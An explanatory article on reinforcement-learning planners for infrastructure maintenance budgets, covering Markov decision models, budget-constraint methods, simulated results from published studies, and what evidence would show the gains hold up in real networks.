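# Reinforcement-learning planners for infrastructure maintenance: the evidence needed before they are trusted with budgets

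## What does a learned maintenance planner decide?

Infrastructure maintenance planning means choosing, usually once a year, which bridges, pipes, roads or tracks to inspect, repair or replace when the budget cannot cover them all. Public agencies have used mathematical optimisation for parts of this work since at least 1980. More recently, researchers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which software improves a decision rule by trying actions and scoring the results. The trials normally take place in a simulator, a computer model of how the assets age, what work costs and when things fail, because experimenting on a real network would mean letting some of its assets decay. The resulting rule, called a policy, gives an action for every situation the decision-maker may face. A planner is software that applies the policy to a real network and produces a work programme.

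### A year's money for pipes

In March, Pittsburgh Water (2026) announced that it would spend more than $89 million to replace 11.1 miles of water main in seven neighbourhoods during 2026 and 2027. That is about 1.2 percent of its roughly 961-mile network, at about $8 million a mile including hydrants, valves and service lines. The utility chooses locations based on how common lead service lines are, whether the mains are undersized or dead-end, how often they have broken, and whether they have outlived their useful life. Milwaukee Water Works reports in *Water Main Replacement Projects* that it replaces about 14 miles a year for $25 million. It ranks mains by an index of condition and likelihood of failure, and brings some jobs forward to coincide with street paving.

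Each stretch of main is an asset, meaning one maintained item. Clamping a leaking joint is a repair, while replacing the pipe is a renewal, which returns the asset to nearly new condition. Assets deteriorate between repairs and renewals, and agencies track the decline with condition ratings. US bridge inspectors grade a bridge's major components from 0 to 9, with 9 the best. Florida's inspectors also look at smaller elements, such as girders and expansion joints, and estimate the percentage of each element in each of four condition states. These range from state 1, which is like new, to state 4, which is bad enough to warrant a structural review, according to Sobanjo and Thompson (2025), in *Enhancement of AASHTOWare Bridge Management for Florida's Bridge Inspection and Asset Management*.

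Postponing a job changes what it will cost later, because the asset deteriorates and prices change. Water enters cracked pavement and weakens the foundation, and a light repair turns into a reconstruction. Bill Buttlar, a civil engineer at the University of Missouri, makes this case for frequent light maintenance in The Spokesman-Review's *Potholes in the street reveal a money problem for cities and states*. In Salina, Kansas, bids for new water main have risen from $388,100 to $1.907 million a mile since 2020 and 2021, according to a city official interviewed by Salina311 (2026). The city aims to build 3.5 miles a year, but the money that would have bought that much at the earlier price would now buy about 0.7 miles. Early renewal can still be the wrong choice, since replacing a pipe ten years too soon wastes ten years of service that has already been paid for.

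### The choice as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model for repeated choices of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is easiest to understand through the example of a single bridge element.

The *state* is whatever the decision-maker knows that bears on the future, here the element's condition from 1 to 4. The *action* is what the agency does this year: nothing, a repair, a renewal. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each state next year, given the present state and the action. Sobanjo and Thompson print this example for an element that the agency leaves alone:

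| State now | Same state next year | One state worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 100% | – |

Such a table, together with similar figures for the effects of repairs, makes up a deterioration model. With these numbers, an element left without maintenance spends on average about 16 years in state 1, 12.5 in state 2 and 11 in state 3, so it takes about 39 years to reach the worst state. Engineers often estimate typical lifetimes first and calculate the table from them. If half of all elements leave a state within t years, the yearly chance of staying in it is 0.5^(1/t), or 94.4 percent when t is 12.

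"Markov" refers to the assumption that an element's state next year depends only on its present state and the action taken, not on how it got there. This is a known simplification. New elements tend to stay in excellent condition for a good while before declining, so the bridge-management software that Florida uses lets the chance of leaving state 1 vary with age, which in MDP terms makes age part of the state.

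Every year also brings a *reward*, a number that scores the result, such as the condition achieved minus the money spent. The *horizon* is the number of years that count, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later rewards. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total. The value Q* of taking action a in state s, and choosing well ever after, satisfies the Bellman equation:

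Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over next year's possible states s′, and the maximum is over next year's possible actions a′. So the value of an action is this year's reward plus the discounted average value of the states it could lead to.

An invented case shows the equation weighing a deferral. Suppose that repairing the element in state 3 costs 1 unit, that replacing it in state 4 costs 5, and that γ is 0.97. Repairing now costs 1. Waiting a year costs 0.97 × (0.911 × 1 + 0.089 × 5), or about 1.32 on average, so waiting loses. With a replacement cost of only 1.2 units the same sum comes to 0.99, and waiting wins by a hair. (Both sums ignore everything after next year, which the full equation would include.)

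The horizon and discount factor determine what a planner can neglect without penalty. With a discount factor γ of 0.97, a failure 40 years away counts about 30 percent as much as one today. It doesn't count at all if the planner has a five-year horizon and isn't scored on the state in which it leaves the network.

### When nobody can see the condition

An MDP assumes that the agency knows the state of its assets, but for buried pipes it mostly does not. The City of Longmont's *Water Line Replacement* page says that water mains are difficult to inspect and some failures are unavoidable, so the city uses breaks, leaks, pipe age and other risk factors to set priorities.

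A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, handles this by separating the true state from what anyone observes. The planner then works from a *belief*, the probability of each possible hidden condition given all past observations and actions. Each year the belief changes twice. Ageing comes first, through the transition probabilities. If an observation o arrives, the planner then multiplies the probability of each condition by the chance of seeing o in that condition, and rescales so that the total is one:

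b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

This example uses made-up but plausible numbers for a pipe that is either sound or poor. Last year the belief was 80 percent sound and 20 percent poor. A sound pipe has a 10 percent chance of turning poor in a year, so before any inspection the belief is now 72 percent sound and 28 percent poor. The inspection method flags 80 percent of poor pipes and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If the result is "poor", the weight for a poor pipe is 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224 and the weight for a sound pipe is 0.72 × 0.10 = 0.072, so the probability that the pipe is poor is 0.224 / 0.296, or about 76 percent. If the result is "sound", that probability drops to about 8 percent.

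Inspection is therefore an action worth paying for, even though it does not change the pipe, when a belief of 76 percent would lead to different work than a belief of 8 percent.

Fard and Yuan (2025) note in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* that a planner can treat the belief itself as the state, which turns the POMDP back into an MDP. But this makes the state space much larger, because every asset in the network then has a continuum of possible probability distributions over four conditions instead of just four possible conditions.

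### Many assets, one budget

Fard and Yuan also write down the version of the problem that an agency actually faces, with n assets, h years and limited money. Let s(i,t) be the condition of asset i at the start of year t, and let x(i,t) be 1 if the agency treats the asset that year and 0 if it does not. The network's level of service is

LoS(t) = Σᵢ w(i) · E[κ(s(i,t))]

where w(i) is the asset's weight (its length, for instance), κ converts a condition into a score, and E takes the expected value, since deterioration is uncertain. If c(i,t) is the unit cost of treatment, spending in year t is

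spend(t) = Σᵢ c(i,t) · w(i) · x(i,t)

and the task is to

maximise (1/h) · Σₜ LoS(t)

subject to lower(t) ≤ spend(t) ≤ upper(t) in every year, and Σₜ spend(t) ≤ total budget.

Public budgets often have a lower limit in practice, because money that a department leaves unspent can be hard to get back. The choice of κ matters more, because it determines what level of service measures. If κ returns the condition rating unchanged, level of service is the average condition of the network. If κ only marks whether an asset has fallen past a threshold, level of service is the share of assets in poor condition. An average can improve while a few assets remain in very bad condition, so choosing κ is a policy decision that someone has to make before learning starts.

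Without the spending limits, the problem would split into n smaller problems, one per asset. Each asset has its own transitions and its own contribution to the score, so its best policy could be worked out separately. A shared budget links the assets, since an expensive job on one leaves less money for the others that year and, because total spending is also limited, in later years.

Fard and Yuan's test case shows how strong the coupling can be. It covers ten sewersheds (areas that drain into the same sewers) in an Ontario municipality. The budget is $500,000 over five years, with between $95,000 and $105,000 to be spent each year. The work is flushing, not renewal, at $3 per unit of length, and the model assumes that flushing resets an area to prime condition. Flushing Sewershed 1 alone costs $103,930, a whole year's budget. In the optimal plan, which an exact solver can still find for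 a problem this small, crews flush Sewershed 1 in years 1 and 4 and do nothing else in those years.

No permitted plan can include Sewershed 2, whatever its condition. Flushing it alone costs about $92,350, which is below the annual minimum, and adding even the smallest other area raises the cost to about $110,170, which is above the maximum. Sewershed 2 started in good condition, at 1.35 on a scale from 1 (pristine) to 5 (failure), and the optimal plan leaves it out for all five years. An engineer who saw only the finished plan could easily assume it was left out because of its condition, although the spending limits alone would have excluded it.

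The other difficulty is the number of possible plans. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations a year, of which 20 fit the annual band. Over five years there are 2⁵⁰ schedules, about 2.25 million of them within budget. With twenty sewersheds there are more than a million combinations a year, of which 7,448 are affordable, and a real utility has thousands of pipes.

### The older optimisers, and what learning adds

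This mathematics predates reinforcement learning. In *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982) described a probabilistic model that produced maintenance policies for every mile of Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network. The system's developers themselves put the savings in its first year, fiscal 1980–81, at $14 million, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, and forecast another $101 million over the next four years. A later account, *20/30 Hindsight*, explains how the Arizona system works. A Markov process describes how pavement worsens with traffic and weather and how funding improves it, and a linear program (a standard method for finding the best solution when costs and constraints are simple sums) finds the cheapest way to keep the network at a set standard.

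Aggregation made this solvable on the computers of 1980. Fard and Yuan explain that a program of the Arizona type recommends what proportion of the assets in each condition to treat. Someone still has to choose which specific roads to resurface.

Pontis did something similar for bridges. Golabi and Shepard (1997), in *Pontis*, reported that over 40 US states were implementing it. The system based its initial predictions on engineers' judgement and updated them as inspection data came in. *Comparison of Pontis Bridge Project Recommendations to Programmed Work*, by Marshall, Robert and colleagues, describes its two stages. The first solves an infinite-horizon, discounted-cost MDP for each type of bridge element, ignoring the budget. The second simulates the programme year by year. It lists candidate projects for each bridge, ranks them by benefit-cost ratio and funds them in that order within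 the budget. For preservation work, the benefit is the saving from doing the job this year instead of next, the same comparison as in the deferral example above.

Pontis is now called AASHTOWare Bridge Management (BrM) and is licensed to over 50 state transportation departments and other agencies, according to a State of Connecticut user manual. Sobanjo and Thompson report that in Florida, BrM scores outcomes on condition, life-cycle cost, safety, mobility and risk, combines the scores into a weighted "utility", and ranks projects by the gain in utility relative to cost. Much planning is less formal. The Technical University of Munich's project page, *Intelligent Infrastructure Maintenance with Deep Reinforcement Learning (INFRA.RELEARN)*, describes current practice across transport, energy and water as mostly fixed rules plus ad-hoc optimisation. These existing rules and rankings are the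 baseline policies that a learned planner has to beat, and a ranking by utility gain is much harder to beat than a rule such as "replace the oldest first".

Reinforcement learning solves the same MDP as the older systems, but in a different way. The older systems got exact solutions by lumping similar assets together, or by fixing a policy first and rationing the money afterwards. Reinforcement learning accepts approximate solutions in order to keep the detail that those simplifications remove. In Fard and Yuan's planner, the state includes the condition of every asset, the year, the current level of service and the fraction of the budget that remains. Neural networks estimate the long-run value of an action, because a table of all the possibilities would be far too large. In principle, such a planner can hold money back this year for work that will probably be needed next year. Its output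 is also a policy rather than a fixed schedule, so if an asset decays faster than expected, next year's choice takes that into account.

However, learned policies are not guaranteed to be optimal, and Fard and Yuan concede that such policies are hard to interpret, which they see as a barrier to trust among infrastructure managers. Their formulation assumes perfect observation and a deterioration model known with certainty, and their largest test has twenty sewersheds. The quality of the simulator used for training also limits how good a learned policy can be.

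### How much the planner decides

A forecast that an engineer may ignore needs less backing than a programme that goes out to contractors on its own. Four levels of authority cover the range:

| Level of authority | What the planner supplies | What must happen before money moves |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Forecasts or scores for individual assets | Engineers build the programme themselves |
| Shortlist | Candidate projects, usually more than the budget can cover | Engineers choose from the list and may add to it |
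| Allocation needing sign-off | A complete programme within the budget | A responsible official approves or amends it |
| Allocation by default | A complete programme within the budget | Nothing, unless somebody objects in time |

South Carolina used Pontis's recommendations as a shortlist for its 2000 bridge programme. Marshall and colleagues report that the state ran the software with a deliberately high budget and got 498 recommended replacements, which the district offices reviewed and cut to 31. Staff then added four bridges that Pontis had not recommended for replacement, for reasons such as site conditions or the need to bring a whole route up to one standard. The 31 had an average rank of 82 on the original list, so the software's ordering and the engineers' choices broadly agreed, but the districts made most of the decisions. Marshall and colleagues concluded from three agencies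 that engineers have to use their judgement to finalise any such plan.

The last two rows of the table can describe the same software. If the responsible official is too busy to review a programme, it waits when sign-off is required, but under allocation by default the money is released anyway. An official who approves every programme without reading it has, in practice, moved the planner from sign-off to allocation by default, although nobody decided to make that change.

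### Why confidence comes slowly

Some maintenance planners get quick feedback on their decisions. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (Tian and Shone, 2026) studies a single repairer who moves between machines that degrade at random, and its numerical experiments include systems that change state 100 times a second. Bridges change much more slowly. Sobanjo and Thompson assembled every usable pair of Florida element inspections made two years apart since December 2015, 532,592 in all. A system that changes 100 times a second would make that many changes in about an hour and a half. In 371,918 of the Florida pairs, about 70 percent, the recorded condition had not changed. Bridges last 50 to 100 years, so the harm from neglecting one this year may not show for decades.

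Serious deterioration is also rare, which makes models of it hard to test. Sobanjo and Thompson built a tool to predict a bridge's 0-to-9 rating from the detailed element data. It was reasonably accurate at the top of the scale but made large errors at ratings 0 to 4, where a planner most needs accurate predictions. They point out that Florida has very few state-maintained bridges with ratings that low.

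A planner's mistakes are hard to trace. A renewed water main will perform well whether or not it was the right one to renew. If the choice was wrong, the damage occurs elsewhere, when an older pipe that was passed over bursts, perhaps six winters later. Reviewing the renewed pipe won't reveal the mistake, and the crew repairing the burst will see only an old pipe that broke. To attribute the burst to the planner, someone would have to know whether a different policy would have renewed that pipe that year.

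## How is a planner trained, and what do its simulated gains show?

A planner learns by trying out maintenance decisions millions of times in a simulator. Researchers can also simulate the same pipe network ageing twice from the same starting condition, once under the old policy and once under the new one, and compare the costs. They cannot do this with a real network. The savings they report usually come from the same simulator the planner was trained in.

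### One pass through the training loop

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, set out a training method that later planners for roads and bridges build on. Their test system is an invented one with ten components, and it fails when no working route remains between two points. Each component is intact, has minor, major or severe damage, or has failed. Every year for 50 years, each component can get no repair, a partial repair or a replacement, with or without an inspection. (Inspecting a part that a crew has just replaced is pointless, which leaves five options.)

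The method uses two kinds of neural network. An *actor* takes in the beliefs about the components' condition and puts out a probability for each option. A *critic* takes in the same beliefs and puts out an estimate of all future costs. One simulated year then goes like this:

1. The program feeds the current beliefs, and the amount of budget already spent, into the actors, and draws one option for each component from the probabilities that come out. Early in training it mostly ignores those probabilities and picks at random, so that it also collects experience of unusual choices.
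2. The simulator charges for the work and for the expected damage, applies the repairs, ages every component by a year and makes up a result for each inspection. Bayes' rule turns these results into new beliefs, as in the pipe example above.
3. The program stores the year's beliefs, choices and costs in a memory called a replay buffer, and draws a random batch of stored years from it.
4. It uses that batch to adjust the weights of the actors and the critic, and moves on to the next year.

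The adjustment depends on a quantity called the *advantage*:

A = c + γ · V(b′) − V(b)

Here c is the year's cost, V(b) is the critic's estimate of future costs at the start of the year, and V(b′) is its estimate at the end. Suppose the critic first estimated 100 units, the year cost 8, and the new estimate is 90. With their discount factor of 0.975, A is 8 + 0.975 × 90 − 100, or −4.25. The year was cheaper than estimated, so the program makes the chosen options slightly more probable in that situation and slightly lowers the critic's estimate. A positive A has the opposite effect.

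A single value of A is weak evidence about a decision, because a sensible repair can come just before a run of bad luck elsewhere in the network. Averaging out that luck takes many repetitions. In *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution*, Saifullah, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2024) trained a planner for a road network in Virginia on 1.1 million simulated histories of 20 years each. The training took eight or nine days on a 96-core computer.

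Many of the stored years come from older versions of the actors, which made different choices. The program therefore weights each record by the probability that the current actors would make the same choices, divided by the probability that the original actors would. Saifullah and colleagues cap this weight at 2 because it can become very large when the original probability was tiny.

Every number in this loop comes from the simulator. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou explicitly assume that the deterioration probabilities are known, so the loop has no step for correcting them with data from real bridges.

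### One small network per asset

The Virginia network has 96 components with ten options each, so there are 10⁹⁶ possible programmes of work every year. That is too many for the simpler design of a single neural network with one output for each programme.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou give each component its own actor in a method called Deep Decentralized Multi-agent Actor Critic (DDMAC). For 96 components with ten options each, the actors need only 960 outputs in total. Each actor chooses without access to the others' choices, but a single critic scores the whole system, and training adjusts every actor using that score. An actor can therefore learn to favour a repair that does little for its own component but keeps a route open.

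In DDMAC, each actor still takes the beliefs about every component as input, which becomes unwieldy in a large network. Saifullah and colleagues' method, DDMAC-CTDE, gives each actor only the beliefs about its own component and the budget spent so far. Only the critic takes the whole network as input, and it is discarded after training. This arrangement is usually called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE).

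The smaller input makes 96 components manageable but limits how the planner can react. In the Virginia model, the city of Hampton loses its connection to the south if three particular bridges all fail. Training can give the actors for these bridges generally cautious policies, and the simulated policies did maintain the largest bridges more consistently than the others. But if two of the three are in bad shape one year, the third bridge's actor receives no information about their condition beyond what is reflected in the total spent.

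### Keeping the plan within budget

Researchers have tried several ways of making a learned planner respect a budget, and the guarantees differ a lot.

The crudest way to keep a planner within budget is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a programme costs too much. Fard and Yuan cite a planner for 200 bridges that handles its life-cycle budget this way. If the penalty is 5 units and an early replacement that breaks the budget saves 6, the best policy is to overspend. A larger penalty makes this less likely, but someone has to find the right size by trial and error, and the planner can spend much of its training exploring programmes that exceed the budget.

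A Lagrange multiplier, λ, replaces the fixed penalty with one that changes during training. If z is the quantity to be limited and α is its cap, the program adds λ · (z − α) to the cost. It raises λ while z is above the cap on average and lowers it while z is below. If training converges, the resulting policy meets the cap *on average*. For example, if the cap is 100 and spending is 70 in half of all simulated futures and 130 in the other half, the constraint is satisfied even though the agency overspends half the time. Fard and Yuan also point to a theoretical result that, when several agents learn together, this procedure may fail to reach the best policy or to converge.

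Their review says DDMAC uses multipliers to enforce budgets, but Andriotis and Papakonstantinou use them to limit risk. They treat budgets as hard constraints. The simulator tracks total spending, gives the total to the actors as an input, and cancels work that would exceed the limit. Richard Bellman considered this approach in 1956, but complained that on the computers of his day it "founders on the reef of dimensionality". Neural networks have made the extra input practical.

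Read literally, the DDMAC formula tests the combined cost of the whole year's programme, so a programme that is one dollar over budget leads to no work at all. A real agency would trim the programme instead, and so would follow a slightly different policy from the one in training. The cap applies to a budget period, five years in both studies, so it does not by itself stop the planner from spending everything in the first year. The formulas also discount the running total of spending. At the Virginia study's factor of 0.97, a dollar spent four years into a period uses up only about 89 cents of the cap, while a finance department would count the whole dollar.

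Fard and Yuan enforce the limits with two levels of decision. An upper network, the Budget Planner, chooses how much to spend this year within the permitted band. A lower one, the Maintenance Planner, gives each asset a priority score. An ordinary optimiser then picks the assets to treat by solving

maximise Σᵢ p(i) · g(i) · x(i)

where p(i) is the priority score, g(i) is the improvement in next year's condition if the agency treats the asset, and x(i) is 1 for treatment and 0 otherwise. The total cost has to stay between the year's minimum and the amount the Budget Planner chose. With every score equal to 1, this is just a search for the best result next year. Training changes the scores so that the yearly choices add up to a good five-year plan. Fard and Yuan call this step a linear-programming projection, although the yes-or-no choices make it a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of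 packing the most value into a limited space.

| Method | If a programme costs too much | Budget guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The simulated agency overspends and its score falls | None |
| Lagrange multiplier | The same, with a penalty that training adjusts | On average at best |
| Running total with cancellation | The work does not happen | Every budget period |
| Two-level planner with yearly optimiser | The optimiser cannot select it | Every year and over the whole plan, if any permitted programme exists |

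Even the guarantee in the last row needs checking in the software, because the published formula for the year's budget probably contains a misprint. It takes the *larger* of the Budget Planner's choice and the amount left after setting aside the minimum for later years. In the first year of the sewer example, the second amount is $500,000 − 4 × $95,000, or $120,000, so the formula would set a budget above the annual limit of $105,000. Taking the smaller amount produces the behaviour that the paper's text describes.

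For very large networks the allocation step can be simpler. Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems*, applied a different planner to 68,800 stretches of pavement. One shared neural network estimates the long-run improvement per dollar for each possible treatment of each stretch. The program then ranks the best treatments by this figure and funds them from the top until the year's money runs out. Pontis used its benefit-cost ratios in much the same way, but it counted the benefit as the saving from doing the job this year instead of next, while this planner uses a learned estimate of long-run benefit.

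All of these methods control spending at the prices assumed in the model. If bids are five times the old price, as they were in Salina, the plan is over budget whichever method produced it.

### How large the simulated gains are

In the ten-component study, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou compared DDMAC with seven conventional policies, tuning those that had adjustable settings. The weakest policies never inspect. The best, which has six adjustable settings, waits until the chance of system failure passes a threshold, then inspects a set number of components, starting with those most likely to fail, and repairs them according to the damage found. Over 50 years, this policy cost 42 percent more than DDMAC.

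DDMAC's simulated gains came partly from spending more on inspections than the three best conventional policies and timing them irregularly, when a result was likely to change the decision. Under tighter budgets, the learned policies cut inspections first and saved the money for major repairs. With a five-year limit of 15 percent of the cost of rebuilding the system, they inspected little apart from one vulnerable component on the shortest surviving route. Lowering the limit from 20 to 15 percent hardly changed total maintenance spending but raised risk sharply.

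The Virginia study is closer to an agency's real problem. It covers 11 bridges and 85 stretches of highway in the Hampton Roads area over 20 years, with six condition targets and a budget of $1.3 billion for every five years. Saifullah and colleagues compared the learned policy with two baselines. One is a set of condition-based rules that they tuned to the simulator, with separate thresholds for bridges and for each class of highway. The other uses the Virginia Department of Transportation's published decision rules for pavement and tuned rules for bridges. They ran each policy starting from perfect condition and from the network's recorded condition in 2021.

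| Starting condition and costs counted | Learned policy | Tuned rules | State's rules, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, all costs | $4.94bn | $5.31bn (+7.5%) | $6.47bn (+31%) |
| As in 2021, all costs | $6.55bn | $7.03bn (+7.3%) | $8.35bn (+27%) |
| Perfect, without end-of-plan charge | $2.04bn | $2.25bn (+10%) | $3.74bn (+83%) |
| As in 2021, without end-of-plan charge | $3.45bn | $3.97bn (+15%) | $5.50bn (+59%) |

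The end-of-plan charge depends on the network's condition when the plan ends. Without it, the planner could save money by letting everything decay in the last few years. The charge is a reasonable precaution, but it makes up 59 percent of the learned policy's total cost when the network starts in perfect condition and 47 percent when it starts in its 2021 condition. The measured advantage therefore depends a good deal on the costs assigned to the years after the plan.

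In the ten-sewershed case that the previous section described, Fard and Yuan trained their two-level planner 100 times, which is unusually thorough. They did the same with deep Q-learning, a standard method that needs one output for every permitted programme. They then added more sewersheds. The last two columns give the average condition of the network, where 1 is pristine and 5 is failure:

| Sewersheds | Permitted programmes per year | Deep Q-learning | Two-level planner |
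|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.4744 | 1.4723 |
| 15 | 364 | 1.6629 | 1.5368 |
| 20 | 7,448 | 1.8128 | 1.5375 |

Fard and Yuan describe the gap at 20 sewersheds as roughly 15 percent, but that figure depends on the scale starting at 1. Measured as distance from pristine condition, the gap is 34 percent. By either measure, the two-level planner handles growth much better than deep Q-learning, as its design would suggest.

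Fard and Yuan report that their planner left the 68,800 stretches of pavement in better overall condition, and took less computing time, than both a genetic algorithm (a search that combines and mutates good plans) and a method that solves a series of linear programs. This is by far the largest network of the four, and nobody can compute the true optimum for a network this size to compare against.

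### Where older methods keep up

With ten sewersheds, the exact optimum scores 1.4687 (lower is better). The two-level planner never reached it in 100 training runs, while deep Q-learning reached it nine times and an earlier hybrid of linear programming and a genetic algorithm reached it 11 times. The hybrid's average score was also slightly better, at 1.4716 against 1.4723.

These differences are tiny, and the two-level planner was fairly consistent. In 86 of the 100 runs it settled on the same plan, which scored 1.4691 and cost about $3,400 less than the optimum. But for the overall average to be 1.4723, the other 14 runs must have averaged about 1.492. An agency that trained the planner once and used the result would have had about a one in seven chance of getting one of those runs. The test also assigns each five-year schedule a single expected condition, so a flexible policy had no surprises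 to respond to. It therefore leaves out one of the main reasons for using a policy instead of a fixed schedule.

The two-level planner's lead grows with the size of the network, but at 15 and 20 sewersheds the only comparison is with deep Q-learning, which has a known weakness on large networks. It would be good to know how the hybrid method performs at those sizes.

In *An investigation of belief-free DRL and MCTS for inspection and maintenance planning*, Koutas, Bismut and Straub (2023) studied a single deteriorating component, a problem simple enough for standard dynamic programming to solve almost exactly. They compared the dynamic programming solution with the results of Monte Carlo tree search and of a neural network that works directly from past measurements and actions, without calculating beliefs. Tree search needs no training phase. At each decision, it simulates many sequences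 of actions to the end of the component's life and picks the action with the best average result.

Dynamic programming beat both the neural network and tree search at every level of measurement error. The neural network had lower average costs than tree search throughout, but the two were comparable for small to medium errors. With large errors, tree search did much worse, even though it had the advantage of exact beliefs.

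Two other findings from this small test are more worrying than the rankings. Repeated training runs produced neural networks with similar average costs but substantially different policies, so a low average cost doesn't show that training has found the one right way to maintain the component. The neural network also achieved its lower average cost partly by accepting occasional failures. When measurement errors were small, tree search cost more on average, but its costs varied less between simulated futures. Average costs don't show this difference in variability, and an agency responsible for a bridge might well prefer the policy with higher but steadier costs.

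In Virginia, the tuned rules cost about 7 percent more than the learned policy, but they meet all six condition targets from both starting points, while the learned policy narrowly misses one target from each. From a perfect start, the learned policy leaves 2.68 percent of interstate lane-miles in very bad condition, against a limit of 2 percent that the researchers had already relaxed from zero. From the 2021 start, it leaves 15.4 percent of interstate and primary roads too rough, against a limit of 15. It also comes closer to the limit on some road targets that it meets. From the 2021 start, it leaves 17.65 percent of interstate and primary roads in deficient condition, against a limit of 18, while the tuned rules leave 12.67 percent. Bridges can be in better condition under the learned policy. From a perfect start, it leaves 0.95 percent of deck area in poor condition, compared with 4.76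 percent under the tuned rules. Part of the learned policy's saving may therefore come from leaving some roads in worse condition, which a comparison of costs alone doesn't show. That may be a good trade where the targets allow it.

### From "cheaper in simulation" to "better"

In Saifullah and colleagues' tables, the learned policy's $4.94 billion is an average over 10,000 simulated futures, with a margin of error of $1.5 million, or 0.03 percent. That margin covers only random variation within the simulator. It would be just as narrow if the bridges in the model aged twice as fast as the bridges in Virginia. It also leaves out differences between training runs, because all 10,000 futures come from one trained network, which the researchers selected from the few runs that they plot.

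A little algebra shows what has to hold for the result to carry over. For any policy, let e be its real cost minus its simulated cost. Then

real saving = simulated saving − (e for the new policy − e for the old policy)

If the simulator is wrong by the same amount for both policies, the errors cancel and the simulated saving is correct. An error that favours the learned policy can make it look cheaper than the tuned rules when it isn't. For the 2021 start, the simulated cost is $6.55 billion for the learned policy and $7.03 billion for the tuned rules. If the real cost were 10 percent higher than simulated for the learned policy and 2 percent higher for the tuned rules, the totals would be about $7.21 billion and $7.17 billion, making the learned policy more expensive.

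One reason to expect errors in this direction is that training favors decisions that cost little in the simulator, whether they are good decisions or the simulator is wrong about them. The tuned rules also come from a search in the same simulator, but they have only a modest number of thresholds to adjust. The 96 actors in the Virginia planner have more than four million weights in total, so they have far more capacity to fit the simulator's peculiarities.

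The ten-component study assumes that an inspection correctly identifies an intact component 84 percent of the time and one with major damage 70 percent of the time. DDMAC buys more inspections than its best rivals, so its performance would suffer more than theirs if real inspectors were less accurate. Training and scoring in one simulator can't reveal this weakness, because both use the same accuracy figures. The scores do measure how well the method optimises, and the 42 percent margin is strong evidence that DDMAC optimises well.

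The choice of baseline matters just as much. In the Virginia study, the same learned policy in the same simulator beats one baseline by 7 percent and another by 27 percent. The claim in the paper's abstract that the policy "vastly outperforms its counterparts" fits only the larger figure.

The larger figure, 27 percent, is also the less informative, because it is a margin over a reduced version of the state's written rules. The state's real procedure starts from a matrix of observed pavement distress, but the researchers lacked that data and used a single condition index instead. They also had no data for the test used on interstates, which drops a weight on the road and measures how far the surface bends. The state did not design its rules to minimise the costs counted in the study, which include drivers' time and the risk of bridge failure. The performance of the state's engineers is still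 unknown, and no highway department simply carries out the output of a decision tree. South Carolina's district offices, for example, threw out most of the list that Pontis produced for them.

The Virginia study takes its road layout, traffic volumes, five-year budget and 2021 starting condition from Hampton Roads, which makes it a much better test than ten invented components. But these real inputs add little evidence about real results, because everything after the starting point is simulated, including the repairs and the ageing of the roads and bridges. The researchers estimated traffic on the bridges from regional totals, because the source had no separate bridge data. They set the loss from a bridge failure at ten times the cost of rebuilding it, plus twice that cost for every year it stays failed. They also left out the federal requirement for regular bridge inspections so that the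 planner could choose when to inspect, which a real agency cannot do freely.

The totals, which run to billions of dollars, combine agency spending, the value of drivers' lost time (at $21.89 an hour for a car), the expected losses from bridge failures and the charge at the end of the plan. The $480 million difference between the learned policy and the tuned rules is therefore not an amount that could be cut from the maintenance budget.

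### A comparison that would carry more weight

The most useful comparison is with the agency's present method, including all the data it normally uses and the changes its engineers normally make. If nobody can reproduce those changes, the projects the agency actually funded are a better substitute than its manual. The comparison should also include a simple rule carefully tuned for the same costs and targets. In the Virginia study, the baselines got three or four days of computing and the planner got eight or nine. That difference is not outrageous, but equal effort would remove doubt about whether the comparison was fair. For a network with thousands of assets, the comparison should also include a plain ranking by benefit per dollar, which would show how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from the yearly optimiser, which uses no learning. On a part of the network small enough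 for an exact solver, comparing the planner with the true optimum shows how much improvement is still possible.

All the policies should face the same budget in undiscounted dollars, the same legal duties and the same information, and they should meet the same targets before researchers compare their costs. If the learned policy misses a limit by half a percentage point, researchers can tighten the limit during training until the policy meets the original one, then report the cost of that version.

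Researchers can compare policies more precisely by running them all through the same simulated futures, using the same random numbers to determine which assets age badly. Every policy then faces the same hard decades, so the difference between two policies is much easier to measure than either one's total. Researchers should also repeat the training from many random starts, as Fard and Yuan did, and report the spread of results. If the agency will use only one of the trained networks, researchers should select it on one set of futures and score it on another, because the winner's lead on the first set is partly luck.

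A study should report agency spending, drivers' delays and failure risk separately rather than as one number. It should also check the targets year by year, because an average over 20 years can hide a bad stretch. In the Virginia runs that Saifullah and colleagues illustrate, the condition limits are no longer met at the end of the plan. The worst one percent of simulated futures should also be reported separately, because the neural network that Koutas and colleagues tested achieved its low average by allowing occasional failures.

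Finally, the planner should be scored in a simulator that it did not train in. Drawing new random futures from the training simulator is not enough. Training in many plausible versions of a simulator, known as domain randomization, makes a policy less dependent on any single set of numbers, but those versions usually share one structure and come from the same team. A second team could build its own model from different inspection records, with its own assumptions about how repairs wear off and how accurate inspectors are, and withhold it from the planner until the test. If a 7 percent lead disappeared in that model, the agency would have found out with only a few weeks of computing.

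## Can past failures and inspections validate the deterioration model?

A second simulator can also be wrong about how real assets age. Many agencies hold decades of inspection ratings and failure reports, and they should not use a deterioration model to set budgets if it can't reproduce those records. Even if the model reproduces them, it may still be wrong, because the records have gaps and because its predictions of ratings, failures and repair effects each need separate evidence.

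### Ratings, failures and repairs need separate evidence

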